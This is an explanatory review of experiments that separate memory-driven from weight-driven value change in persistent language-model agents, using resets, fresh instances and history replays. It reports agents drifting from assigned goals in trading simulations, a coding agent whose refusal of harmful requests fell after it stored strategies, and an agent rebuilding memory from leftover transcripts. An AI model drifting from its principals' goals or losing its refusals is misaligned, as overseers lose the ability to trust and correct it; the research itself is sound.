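# Separating memory-driven from weight-driven value change in persistent language-model agents

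## What a persistent agent carries between sessions and what counts as a change in its values

A persistent agent is a language model run by software that carries information from one session to the next. Companies use such agents for work that lasts weeks or months, such as customer service, programming and purchasing. Over that time, an agent can come to act on different aims than it began with. The change may be in its memory, meaning the notes, logs and past conversations that the model reads, or in its weights, the numbers inside the model that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Every output depends on both, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which one changed, and the two cases need different repairs. Researchers try to separate them with experiments that clear, replay, exchange or restore one while leaving the other unchanged.

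In Project Vend, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run an agent of this kind, nicknamed Claudius, which kept a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for a long period. Claudius researched products, maintained stock and set prices. The running example below is a similar but invented agent, a purchasing assistant that has ordered supplies for a manufacturer for six months. In its first weeks, when the cheapest supplier had a poor safety record, the assistant usually paid more for a safer one. Now, in the same situation, it usually takes the cheapest offer.

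### The parts of the agent

| Part | In the purchasing assistant | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The general model, which the company rents from a developer | The developer trains new versions and the company switches to them; ordinary use changes nothing |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights, fitted to this company's orders, that software can attach or remove | A training job or generator program that the company runs |
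| Self-description | A standing text, loaded into every session, on who the agent is and how to act | Staff, and the agent itself if it may edit the file |
| Context | All the text the model reads when it produces its next output | Every new message; a new session starts a new context |
| Memory store | Supplier notes, daily logs, summaries of negotiations | The agent, staff and automatic clean-up jobs |
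| Retrieval | The step that selects records from the store and puts them into the context | Engineers change the method; its results also shift as the store grows |

A company that rents a model can usually tell when the weights change. Anthropic releases each updated version under a new name and does not change the weights behind an existing one. But some of its older names are aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot, so an agent set up with an alias could receive new weights without the customer changing any settings. More often, the switch is deliberate. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs made several changes for the second phase of their shop experiment, and one of the major ones was a model upgrade. The shopkeeper kept the same name.

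The memory store changes far more often than the weights. In the commercial system that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the store is a directory of text documents that both the agent and developers can edit. The agent reads and edits them with ordinary file tools, but developers can attach the store in a read-only mode that blocks the agent's writing. The system saves a version at every change, so a developer can restore earlier text. However, it may delete versions after 30 days, except recent versions of documents still in use. The exact memory from month one may therefore no longer exist in month six unless someone exported it.

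Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that can also write memory between sessions. A model chosen by the developer reads a memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, then writes a reorganised copy that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights, leaving the original store unchanged. A line in the purchasing assistant's notes such as "the company cares most about price" could therefore come from the assistant, a manager, or a different model's summary of dozens of sessions.

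How often the model reads a sentence also depends on which file contains it. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a guide to the files of one widely documented agent program, the model reads the operating instructions, the persona file and the user profile in every session, but reads detailed daily logs only when a memory tool retrieves them from disk. The agent can move sentences between these files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text of the persona file, invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user when it changes the file.

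The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations that connect an agent's memory store to its model. Formation turns the products of a session into candidate records. Evolution merges these into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what has little use. Retrieval computes a signal m = R(M, o, Q) from the store M, the current observation o and the task Q, and the model acts on o, m and Q. The model therefore has access to the store only through m. If the store doubles in size, the same request can retrieve different records even if the search code is unchanged. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula with the same structure, in which memory affects the output through a retrieval term and the weights stay fixed.

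### Value change, defined by what the agent favours

Here, a value change is a lasting shift in which aim the agent favours when its aims conflict. An experimenter can measure this shift in the assistant's stated preferences by asking it which of two considerations should win. The experimenter can also measure the shift in its choices, for example by giving it 100 simulated orders in which the cheaper supplier has the worse safety record and counting how often it buys the cheaper goods. Orders in which one supplier is both cheaper and safer don't measure the assistant's priorities, since either priority leads to the same purchase. The shift is lasting if it recurs in later sessions and under different wordings without anyone prompting for it.

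New knowledge can change what a purchasing assistant buys without changing its values. If the assistant drops a supplier after learning that the supplier's safety certificate has expired, it is still pursuing the same aim as before. Testers can control for this by writing all the relevant facts into each test order, so that the earlier and later agents decide on the same information.

Beliefs and values are harder to separate than this suggests. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that some new beliefs change what an agent's goals mean in practice. An agent might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems and store that conclusion. It would then apply its old aim of being helpful and harmless to people very differently. Under the definition above, this is a value change if it alters how the agent chooses between conflicting aims,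 even though the stored record looks like a belief. Herd offered only anecdotal evidence, described the early signs as noisy, and proposed testing the idea with memory systems available at the time.

A changed instruction can alter an agent's behavior without changing its values. If a manager writes "price first until the end of the quarter", the assistant may obey because it has always done what managers ask. Removing the instruction and testing again is usually enough to tell whether the assistant's values changed. This test is less conclusive when the agent edits its own self-description, because the instruction is then a product of the agent's own history.

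A temporary role that ends with the session is not a change in an agent's values. For example, a purchasing assistant might play a ruthless negotiator for an afternoon and behave as before in the next session. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes a command in the Hermes agent that applies a different personality for one session without editing any file. According to the same guide, the software assembles the context at the start of a session, so an edit to the agent's self-description has no effect until a restart. An experimenter who tests the agent before restarting it would miss the effect of the edit.

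*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related term, goal drift, for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory. Because this definition includes the cause, it excludes behaviour that moved because the agent's weights changed, so the term is unsuitable for experiments meant to find out which part changed. The existing evidence is also limited, because most studies measure personality, habits, stated opinions or safety behaviour, which provide only indirect evidence about lasting aims.

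### Notation

Let Y(W, M) stand for the measured tendency of an agent with weights W and memory M, with all other inputs held fixed. M covers the memory store and any earlier conversation still in the agent's context. For the purchasing assistant, Y is the share of conflict orders in which it takes the cheaper and less safe offer. Y is an average over many runs because language models can answer the same question differently each time.

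The inputs that must stay the same include the test questions, the retrieval method, the self-description, and the agent's tools and workflow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists tools and workflow, along with the model and the memory, as parts that a self-improving agent can alter. If the agent has rewritten its self-description, the experimenter has to vary that text as a separate factor.

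Write W0 and M0 for the starting state and W1 and M1 for the later one. The observed shift is then

Y(W1, M1) − Y(W0, M0).

Suppose the assistant took the cheaper offer in 20 of 100 test orders at the start and takes it in 65 of 100 now. The observed shift is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. This shift could appear if the company upgraded the model in month four, or if it kept the old model while the assistant accumulated notes about cost savings. Dividing the shift between weights and memory requires measuring both Y(W1, M0), the new weights with the old memory, and Y(W0, M1), the old weights with the new memory. Normal operation does not provide these measurements.

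### Why memory in an adapter counts as weights

Some developers put an agent's experience into an adapter and call the result memory. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, built a system of this kind called CLAM, short for Carried Latent Adapter Memory. A separate network reads the model's internal activity during past sessions and produces an adapter from it in a single pass, with no further training. A conventional text search supplies exact details such as names and dates. The answer to a question q is

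y = f<sub>θ+ΔW</sub>(q, C),

where θ stands for the weights of the base model, ΔW for the adapter and C for the retrieved text. In each layer that it modifies, ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, which keeps it small. The software adds it to θ before the model produces anything.

The name "memory" has a basis, since the content of ΔW comes from past sessions. Hu and colleagues count parametric memory as one of three forms of agent memory, alongside text and latent states. According to *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026), an earlier system, InfiniteICL, treats the adapter as long-term memory and the context as short-term memory. These labels describe the adapter's purpose. The location of a change depends on what an operator would need to restore, and by that test the adapter belongs to W. The CLAM formula groups the adapter with θ and the retrieved text with the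 question. Deleting every text record leaves ΔW in place, and ΔW has no readable lines that an operator could delete individually.

The two channels also seem to carry different things. Suri and Manocha tested questions about the content of past conversations and found that the adapter added 12 to 15 percentage points of accuracy where the text search had missed the evidence, and 4 to 5 points even when the search had perfect access to the right passages. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) examined writing style, which is a little closer to a disposition. For 50 fiction writers, it compared an adapter trained on each writer's texts with retrieval from the same texts, and only the adapter picked up the writer's style. If aims behave like style in this respect, which nobody has shown, an adapter could change an agent's aims without any single record that states the new aim.

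CLAM also keeps a compact internal state, which it updates each session and uses to generate the adapter. An experimenter could overlook this state and remove only the adapter, but the adapter would return the next time the system generated one. Restoring W0 in such an agent means rolling back both the adapter and the state.

### Carrier and origin

The carrier of a change is the component that now holds it, so restoring that component would undo the change. The origin is the component or experience that first produced the change. The two appear to differ in an experiment from Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026). The agent began with a self-description that stressed caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers and let the agent store memories of conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original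 self-description. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five risky workplace tasks showed the decisive manner.

The untouched agent scored 2.0. With the edited self-description and the memories, the agent scored 7.0, and after the self-description was restored, it scored 5.4. Tallam calculates that (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68 of the shift survived. The restored agent had the same weights and self-description as the untouched one and differed only in memory, so memory carried the remaining shift, and inspecting the self-description alone would not have revealed it. Tallam takes the edit to be the origin of the shift.

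The evidence for what carried the change is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Tallam did not test an agent that kept its cautious self-description and met the same impatient users, so those conversations might have made the agent more decisive even without the edit. A follow-up pilot with two other models compared the meaning of the answers and found ratios of about 0.78 and 0.80. The pilot's memory was 50 generic technical questions and answers written in advance, and Tallam concedes that any added text might have changed the answers as much. Both experiments examined the manner of answering, and neither tested aims.

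A change can also pass from memory into weights. If the company trains the purchasing assistant's adapter on six months of the assistant's logs, a tendency that began as a few notes about savings in the memory store ends up in the adapter, so its carrier is now W.

Undoing a change requires knowing its carrier, while knowing its origin helps keep it from coming back. Clearing the store would not remove the tendency in the adapter, and a note that the assistant reads every morning would still be there after its old weights were restored. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it had stored strategies from earlier tasks. Its weights had not changed, so restoring an earlier version of them could not have reversed the drop.

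Research on unlearning, the deliberate removal of information from a model, has measured the effect of treating only the weights or only the memory, though for facts rather than values. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a medical agent forget 100 exam questions held in both its weights and its memory store. The agent answered 89.33% of them correctly before treatment, 85.67% after only the memory was cleared, 74.33% after only the weights were treated, and 73.00% after both were treated. On this measure, nearly all the removable knowledge was in the weights, so clearing only the memory achieved very little.

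Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested the opposite repair. They applied three unlearning methods to the weights of each of two models, then attached a memory store and asked about the fictitious authors the models were supposed to have forgotten. Answers moved closer to the forgotten facts in five of the six cases. In the clearest case, the score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 16.8% to 30.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore what unlearning removed. However, a caption in the same paper describes the store as containing no record of the forgotten author. If that is right, the store cannot have supplied the facts, and the retrieved records about other authors may only have made the wording more similar. Either way, the score for the weights alone was a poor predictor of the score for the whole agent. On one of the two models,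 the method that scored lowest with the weights alone scored highest of the three once the agent had both memory and a search tool.

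## Memory resets and fresh-instance controls

In a reset, the experimenter clears some or all of an agent's context and memory store, then tests the agent again. If the purchasing assistant goes back to favouring safe suppliers once its notes are gone, the notes probably caused the change. A fresh instance is a new copy of the agent with an empty context and memory store, and it shows how the agent behaves with no history.

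*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for measuring whether an agent has learned from experience. It defines the benefit of accumulated memory at time t as

ΔP<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>stateful</sub>(t) − P<sub>reset</sub>(t),

where the two terms are the agent's performance on a task with and without its accumulated experience. The paper is about skill, but an experimenter can apply the same subtraction to the share of test orders in which the assistant takes the cheaper and less safe offer. Both conditions need the same model, the same task and the same limits on context, retrieval and computation. Even then, the difference need not identify what produced it. The experienced agent may have a conversation history, tools in a particular state and a memory store, and a reset can remove all of these at once. Experimenters can learn more by clearing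 the parts separately.

### What each kind of reset removes

The mildest reset starts a new session, which clears the old conversation from the context but keeps the memory store, so the agent can still retrieve its records. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that ran for tens of hours with this reset every hour. Without it, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Since the agents' workspace files survived each reset, the idling probably came from the long session and not from the stored notes. The comparison is imperfect because the software told each agent to update its memory files five minutes before the reset. An experimenter who wants to remove only the context should save a copy of the store first and give the agent no warning.

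A stronger reset also empties the memory store. It has to include a new session, or records that the agent retrieved earlier will still be in its context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists two alternatives to emptying the store: blocking writes, so that the agent can use old records but not add new ones, and blocking reads, so that the records remain but the agent cannot retrieve them. In a test of the purchasing assistant, blocking reads should have the same immediate effect as deleting the notes, while preserving them for later study.

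An experimenter can also restore the original self-description while keeping the memory, to test whether the self-description alone carried the change. The agent has to restart before the test so that it loads the restored text.

A full reset clears the context and the store, restores the self-description and removes anything else the agent has left behind. To check that the reset missed nothing, the experimenter can build a fresh instance from the original installation on a clean machine. The fresh instance can run on the current weights or on the original weights, if someone archived them.

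| First condition | Second condition | What a difference between them isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in its running session | New session, store kept | Text in the old context |
| New session, store kept | New session, store cleared | Records in the memory store |
| Current self-description, memory kept | Original self-description, memory kept | The edits to the self-description |
| Old installation after a full reset | Fresh instance on the same weights | Leftover state that the reset missed |
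| Fresh instance on current weights | Fresh instance on archived original weights | The change in weights, for an agent without memory |

Suppose the purchasing assistant takes the cheaper offer in 65 of 100 test orders in its running session, 63 in a new session with its notes, 24 after staff clear the notes, and 20 after they also restore the self-description. Clearing the notes removed 39 points of the assistant's 45-point shift. The split might have been different if staff had restored the self-description first, because some notes may matter only to an agent whose self-description stresses cost. For the same reason, the last comparison in the table can miss a change in weights that affects behaviour only when the old notes are present.

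The agent may also not have started with an empty store. If the purchasing assistant began with a file of supplier rules, its fresh instance needs that file too. Otherwise the experimenter would be comparing the current agent with one that never existed.

Resets can change an agent's choices by removing knowledge. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reset the agent's code environment partway through a task and measured accuracy on the later turns. The reset raised accuracy on tasks where an uninterrupted agent had done badly and lowered it where that agent had done well. Some of this may be chance, because the benchmark grouped tasks by the uninterrupted agent's accuracy on those same turns, and a task that went badly through bad luck will tend to go better on a second attempt. Still, a purchasing assistant could plausibly choose an unsafe supplier after a reset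 because it has lost the record of the supplier's accidents, unless the test order mentions them.

### Why a full reset of an unchanged model always works

Most language models keep nothing between calls. If the weights W0 have not changed either, the model's answer depends only on its input and on random sampling. Let x0 be the complete input in the baseline test, made up of the original self-description, the starting memory and a test order. After a full reset, the software sends x0 again. The probability of each answer y is p(y | W0, x0) on both occasions, so

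Y<sub>after full reset</sub> = Y(W0, M0) = Y<sub>baseline</sub>,

apart from sampling noise.

This recovery would happen whether the assistant had adopted a new aim, obeyed an instruction in its notes or copied their tone, so observing it gives no evidence about which explanation is right. It also does not strengthen the case that memory carried the change, because the experimenter already knew that only the memory differed.

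A partial reset is informative because its result is not known in advance. For example, an agent with its original self-description and six months of notes receives an input that the baseline agent never received. A full reset is also informative when the experimenter is unsure whether the weights changed or whether the reset reached everything. If the old behaviour does not return, the weights changed, the reset was incomplete, or both.

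*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (2026) used resets on an agent whose weights can change, though the agent was a minimal one made of simulated spiking neurons, not a language model. Clearing its memory of past episodes and its short-lived neural activity left some learned behaviour in place. Resetting a set of slowly changing weights as well removed the remaining behaviour, so those weights carried it. The equivalent for a language-model agent would be to clear the memory, test, and then remove the adapter or reload the original weights.

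### Hidden state outside the memory store

Traces of an agent's earlier work can also remain in its working environment. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents under two conditions with the same request, system prompt, software and budget. The agent starts either with the original code repository or machine, or with the machine as a previous agent left it, including that agent's code, tests, documentation and notes. Nobody tells the new agent about the earlier attempt, but it may be able to read traces such as the command history.

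The second condition is like installing a fresh purchasing assistant on the old assistant's computer. If the old assistant left a spreadsheet ranking suppliers by price, the new one might find and follow it. An experimenter who cleared only the memory store could then wrongly conclude that the weights had changed. Running another fresh instance on a clean machine would reveal the mistake.

Some agents search for leftovers. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, one agent had no memory store, and its conversation was repeatedly summarized automatically as it worked. It learned to search files that the surrounding software had left on disk, and built its own memory from old transcripts. Summaries can also be left behind, because deleting a daily log does not delete a summary that a clean-up job has already made from it.

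Tools can also carry state from one session to another. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gives the example of an agent that registers a data-formatting tool with its preferred date format. When another agent later calls a tool of that name, it gets dates in the first agent's format, and an ordinary log shows only a successful call.

Wang measured how well several remedies reduced drift, meaning deviation from expected behaviour. A hard reset to the initial state lowered average drift by about a third, from 0.101 to 0.067. The best remedy, which combined periodic resets with rolling the agent back when it drifted too far, lowered it by 47%. A complete reset should have removed all drift caused by surviving state. The remaining drift may have come from state that the reset missed or from ordinary variation between runs. With only nine trials per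 remedy and no uncontaminated agent for comparison, the results can't separate these explanations. The experimenter also set up the conditions that caused the drift, so it does not show that agents developed new aims.

Testing too soon can also hide an effect. In another of Wang's experiments, a planted false fact appeared in none of the five answers from each of two small models at the start, but in all five 20 turns later. An agent that keeps its memory store may behave normally in its first reply after a reset and change once it has retrieved more records, so a test should continue for several turns.

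### Tallam's ratchet experiment

Tallam's 2026 experiment, introduced in the previous section, was a partial reset that restored the agent's self-description but kept its memory. Tallam called the result a ratchet because changing the visible text back did not fully restore the behaviour.

GPT-4.1 mini answered five workplace questions, such as whether to rush out a security patch that might break a large customer's system. GPT-4.1 scored the decisive manner of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment had four conditions:

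| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Cautious | None | 2.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Conversations with impatient users | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Cautious | Conversations with impatient users | 5.4 |

Restoring the cautious self-description removed 1.6 points of the five-point shift, giving the residual ratio of 0.68 mentioned earlier. The comparison with the baseline is informative because the reverted agent received an input that the baseline agent did not.

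The exact ratio is uncertain because the edited self-description had already raised the score to 7, the top of the scale, before the agent had any memory. The experiment therefore could not detect any further effect of memory in the third condition. If memory did have a further effect, the true shift was larger than five points and the share that survived was smaller than 0.68. The scoring model also saw the current self-description along with each answer, which could have influenced its scores.

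In the conversations stored in memory, users also directly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to their team than completeness, and to put the next step before any uncertainty. An agent that answers decisively after reading those messages may only be doing what its team asked. Under the previous section's definition, that would be a changed instruction, not a changed value. One way to check is to have a different team, with no stated preference for speed, ask the same questions.

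Tallam did not run a full reset in this experiment. A reset would have repeated the baseline condition, with the same weights, the cautious self-description and no memory, so the score would have been about 2.0 again.

### The 240-response pilot

Tallam's follow-up pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It gave each model ten security-related tasks, with three random seeds and the same four types of condition, for a total of 2 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 240 responses. In place of a scoring model, it used two measures of how far each response was from the baseline response to the same task. One counted the character edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the second compared their meaning using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. For each task and seed, the residual ratio was

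H = drift<sub>reverted</sub> / drift<sub>edit and memory</sub>.

The average ratios on character edits were 0.92 for GPT-4o mini and 0.95 for Claude Haiku 4.5, higher than the 0.78 and 0.80 on meaning. For all four ratios, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 0.30, the threshold Tallam had set two days earlier.

The ratios are based on distance from the baseline, regardless of direction, so even values this close to 1 may not mean that most of the change survived. A response can move just as far by becoming shorter as by becoming more decisive. GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters in the baseline condition and 575 after the self-description was restored to its original wording, possibly because the 50 questions and answers in memory were themselves short. Tallam therefore gives the character-edit results less weight than the meaning results.

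The meaning results have a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5's average drift from the baseline was 0.130 with the edited self-description alone and 0.145 after the original was restored, when only the memory differed from the baseline. Drift could be larger after the restoration if any added text changes the answers.

A more basic obstacle is that the pilot used 50 prewritten memory items that did not depend on whether anyone had edited the self-description. In the reverted condition, the models received the cautious self-description and those 50 items. An agent whose self-description had never been edited would have received exactly the same input if given the same items. The input therefore could not carry any trace of the edit, and the pilot measured only the effect of adding 50 items unrelated to it. To detect a lasting influence of the edit, the experiment would need to compare memories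 that the agent wrote under the edited text with memories that it wrote under the original text.

Tallam notes that the pilot lacked a condition in which the self-description is restored to its original wording and the memory is emptied. Tallam also acknowledges that a stateless model would receive exactly the same input in this condition as at baseline, so its drift should be zero or close to it. The condition could confirm that the software had cleared everything. With new random seeds, it would also show how much two responses from an untouched agent normally differ. The pilot did not measure this, because it compared each baseline response with itself, which made the baseline drift zero automatically.

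Tallam plans to include this condition in a larger factorial study, which would generate 2,700 responses from three models under six conditions. The main statistic for detecting an effect of memory would be

R = drift<sub>reverted</sub> / drift<sub>reverted and cleared</sub>.

Since the denominator should be close to zero, R will be very large or undefined if adding the memory changes the responses at all, so R can't show whether the content of the memory mattered. Another planned condition, which uses irrelevant filler text of the same length, is better suited to that question. Tallam has deposited the plan and code in a public archive, but the paper contains no results from the study.

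### The same model before and after context accumulates

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's answers change as its context grows. They asked each model a question with no earlier context, had it complete a task, and then asked the question again. The first answer serves as a fresh-instance baseline, so the experiment compares Y(W0, M1) with Y(W0, M0), where M1 is the context from the task. Clearing that context would have recreated the starting condition, so a reset would have added little.

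In two tasks, the models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety-related requests with another model. One task was a debate between opposing positions. In the other, a model tried to persuade its partner with a specified technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the remaining two tasks, the models read up to 80,000 words of a political text or researched it on the web, and the test questions covered 51 political issues.

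Geng and colleagues recorded how often a model's position changed, both in its stated answers and in its actions. For actions, the model had to say what it would do or choose between software tools, and GPT-5-mini judged which position the choice reflected. The results for the four models that took part in both the debate and reading tasks were:

| Model | Debate, statements | Debate, actions | Reading, statements | Reading, actions |
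|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate, and in 72.7% when its partner tried to persuade it with facts. Reading had a smaller effect; the largest shift in statements was 27.2%, for Grok 4, which did not take part in the debates. Web research changed only 1.7% of GPT-5's statements, perhaps because the research software passed on short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

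Statements and actions did not always change together. GPT-5's statements shifted more than its actions in the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's actions shifted more than its statements. In longer persuasion experiments with these two models, statements changed early and then levelled off, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An experimenter who checked only what an agent says could miss part of the effect of its history.

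Some of the gap may come from how the researchers classified actions. In one example, a model working at a border checkpoint denied entry to a traveller with missing documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. The model could just as well have been applying the existing rules.

A model can give different answers to the same question by chance, but Geng and colleagues report no control in which they asked a question twice without adding context in between. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p each time, independently, two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.93, this is about 13%, close to GPT-5's shift after reading. The researchers tested the shifts after reading against zero, which is too low a baseline if answers vary in this way. The debate questions may have been especially prone to chance reversals, since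 they chose topics on which models often disagreed.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the results. Random reversals of this kind can't average more than 50%, well below GPT-5's 72.7% under persuasion with facts. After the models read a text, their statements also tended to move towards its political side, which random variation would not cause.

As a control on the content of the reading, the researchers hid the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each political question and measured the shift again in Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The shift did not consistently shrink, so they concluded that the broader framing of the text mattered more than specific information about the issue. But a long political text with some sentences hidden still has a political slant, so this test does not replace a control with neutral text or no text.

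Geng and colleagues asked the final questions immediately after each task and did not test how long the shifts lasted. Their results show changes in stated opinions and related choices within one context, which may not amount to lasting changes in aims. In a persistent agent, such a shift could reach later sessions if the agent saved the text, or its own conclusions about it, in its memory store. Repeating the questions in a new session with the same memory store would test this.

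## Replaying a recorded history to the same model or to another

A reset tests an agent without its history. In a replay, the experimenter gives a model a recorded history as if it had just happened and observes what the model does next. If the purchasing assistant's original model starts choosing unsafe suppliers after reading six months of the assistant's records, those records are enough to produce the shift without any change in weights.

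### The procedure

The experimenter lets one agent, the source, work through part of a task and saves everything its model read and wrote. From then on this text stays fixed. The experimenter hands it to a recipient model at a chosen point and lets the recipient continue. For comparison, the recipient also does the whole task from the beginning and so builds up its own history. If H<sub>A</sub> is the history of source A, and W<sub>B</sub> and H<sub>B</sub> are the weights and own history of recipient B, the effect of the inherited history is

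Y(W<sub>B</sub>, H<sub>A</sub>) − Y(W<sub>B</sub>, H<sub>B</sub>).

Both terms use the same weights, self-description, tools and remaining tasks. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of difference for every pairing of nine models, in conversations where the recipient wrote only the last turn. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 showed a statistically significant effect on a reading-comprehension test and 18 did on an instruction-following test, compared with about four expected by chance on each. The sum of one number for the source model and one for the recipient predicted 70% and 74% of the variation between pairings on the two tests. Some models were therefore more easily influenced than others, whichever model had written the history.

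The experimenter can also replay a history to the model that produced it. Replaying it without changes is as uninformative as a full reset of an unchanged model, since only random variation between runs can alter the result. The replay becomes useful when the experimenter shortens the history, removes part of it or edits an instruction. For example, replaying one month of the purchasing assistant's history, then two, then three, could show when its choices begin to shift. The experimenter needs the context the model read in each session, because the full memory store also contains records the agent never retrieved.

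### Inherited text and inherited circumstances

A recipient often inherits the results of earlier work along with its record. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, separated the two in coding agents. A cheaper model began fixing a problem in a code repository, and a stronger model took over partway through. The stronger model always inherited the edited files, but the researchers varied how much of the cheaper model's record it read. They compared these runs with ones where the stronger model started from the original files. The table gives the share of problems solved for two pairs of models, averaged over seven takeover points.

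| What the stronger model inherited | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Edited files and the cheaper model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Edited files and the full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |

With the Claude models, the edited files lowered the success rate by 6.8 points, and the full record lowered it by another 3.2. With the GPT models, the files lowered it by 4.0 points and the record by another 12.2. Comparing only the first and last rows would have led an experimenter to attribute the whole loss to the record's text.

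When the stronger model worked first, its record helped the cheaper model. Removing the record while keeping the files lowered the success rate from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT pair.

These experiments measured skill, but a test of aims has the same problem. A purchasing assistant that takes over an open contract with an unsafe supplier might keep buying from that supplier because cancelling is expensive, even if the old records don't influence it. The experimenter can check this by leaving the contract in place and removing the records.

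### The trading test

Most replay experiments on conflicting aims use a simulated investment fund. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulation, in which an agent managed the fund's portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited one goal or the other, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal but no direct instruction to switch.

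In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then return to its main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents tended to drift, either buying the wrong stocks or failing to sell the ones they had accumulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its main goal best, with almost no drift after more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments).

Arike and colleagues then altered the history to find out why longer phases led to more drift. When they replaced it with one token repeated to the same length, most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They concluded that agents imitate the pattern of their own earlier responses, but called the evidence only suggestive because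 most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copied the random strings could not trade, which was scored as maximum drift, so the result is clearer evidence of imitation than of a change of goal.

Another control emptied the context but kept the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the temporary phase, which suggests that the inherited stocks alone did not cause it.

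Arike and colleagues also ran an early takeover experiment. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Large differences between the two models remained, and most of the individual effects were not statistically significant.

All of these goals came from a prompt. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the study did not cover goals acquired in training. The test measures how firmly an agent keeps to an assigned goal. It comes closer to testing aims than a personality questionnaire does, but it is still partly a test of obedience.

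### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the trading test to find out whether models that keep to their goal when they work alone also do so after reading another model's drifting history. They measured drift at each time step t as

GD<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S<sub>t</sub> − C<sub>t</sub>) / T<sub>t</sub>,

where S<sub>t</sub> is the money invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal, C<sub>t</sub> is the money in stocks that suit the competing goal, and T<sub>t</sub> is the total budget. A score of 0 means that the whole budget serves the assigned goal, and a score of 1 means that it all serves the competing one. For example, an agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3. Money left uninvested counts half as much as money in the wrong stocks.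 The score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its investments can return to 0.

The agent's assigned goal was to maximise profit, but it faced pressure from emails and news to care about emissions. Each trading experiment used ten random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the messages. When each model worked from the start for 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, while every newer model tested showed zero or very nearly zero drift.

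The takeover test used one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The other models continued this run for ten steps under the same kind of pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

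This is good evidence that a model's behaviour with its own history may not predict its behaviour with an inherited one. It is weaker evidence about drifting histories in general, because all the takeovers continued a single run of GPT-4o mini. Most models also varied considerably between seeds.

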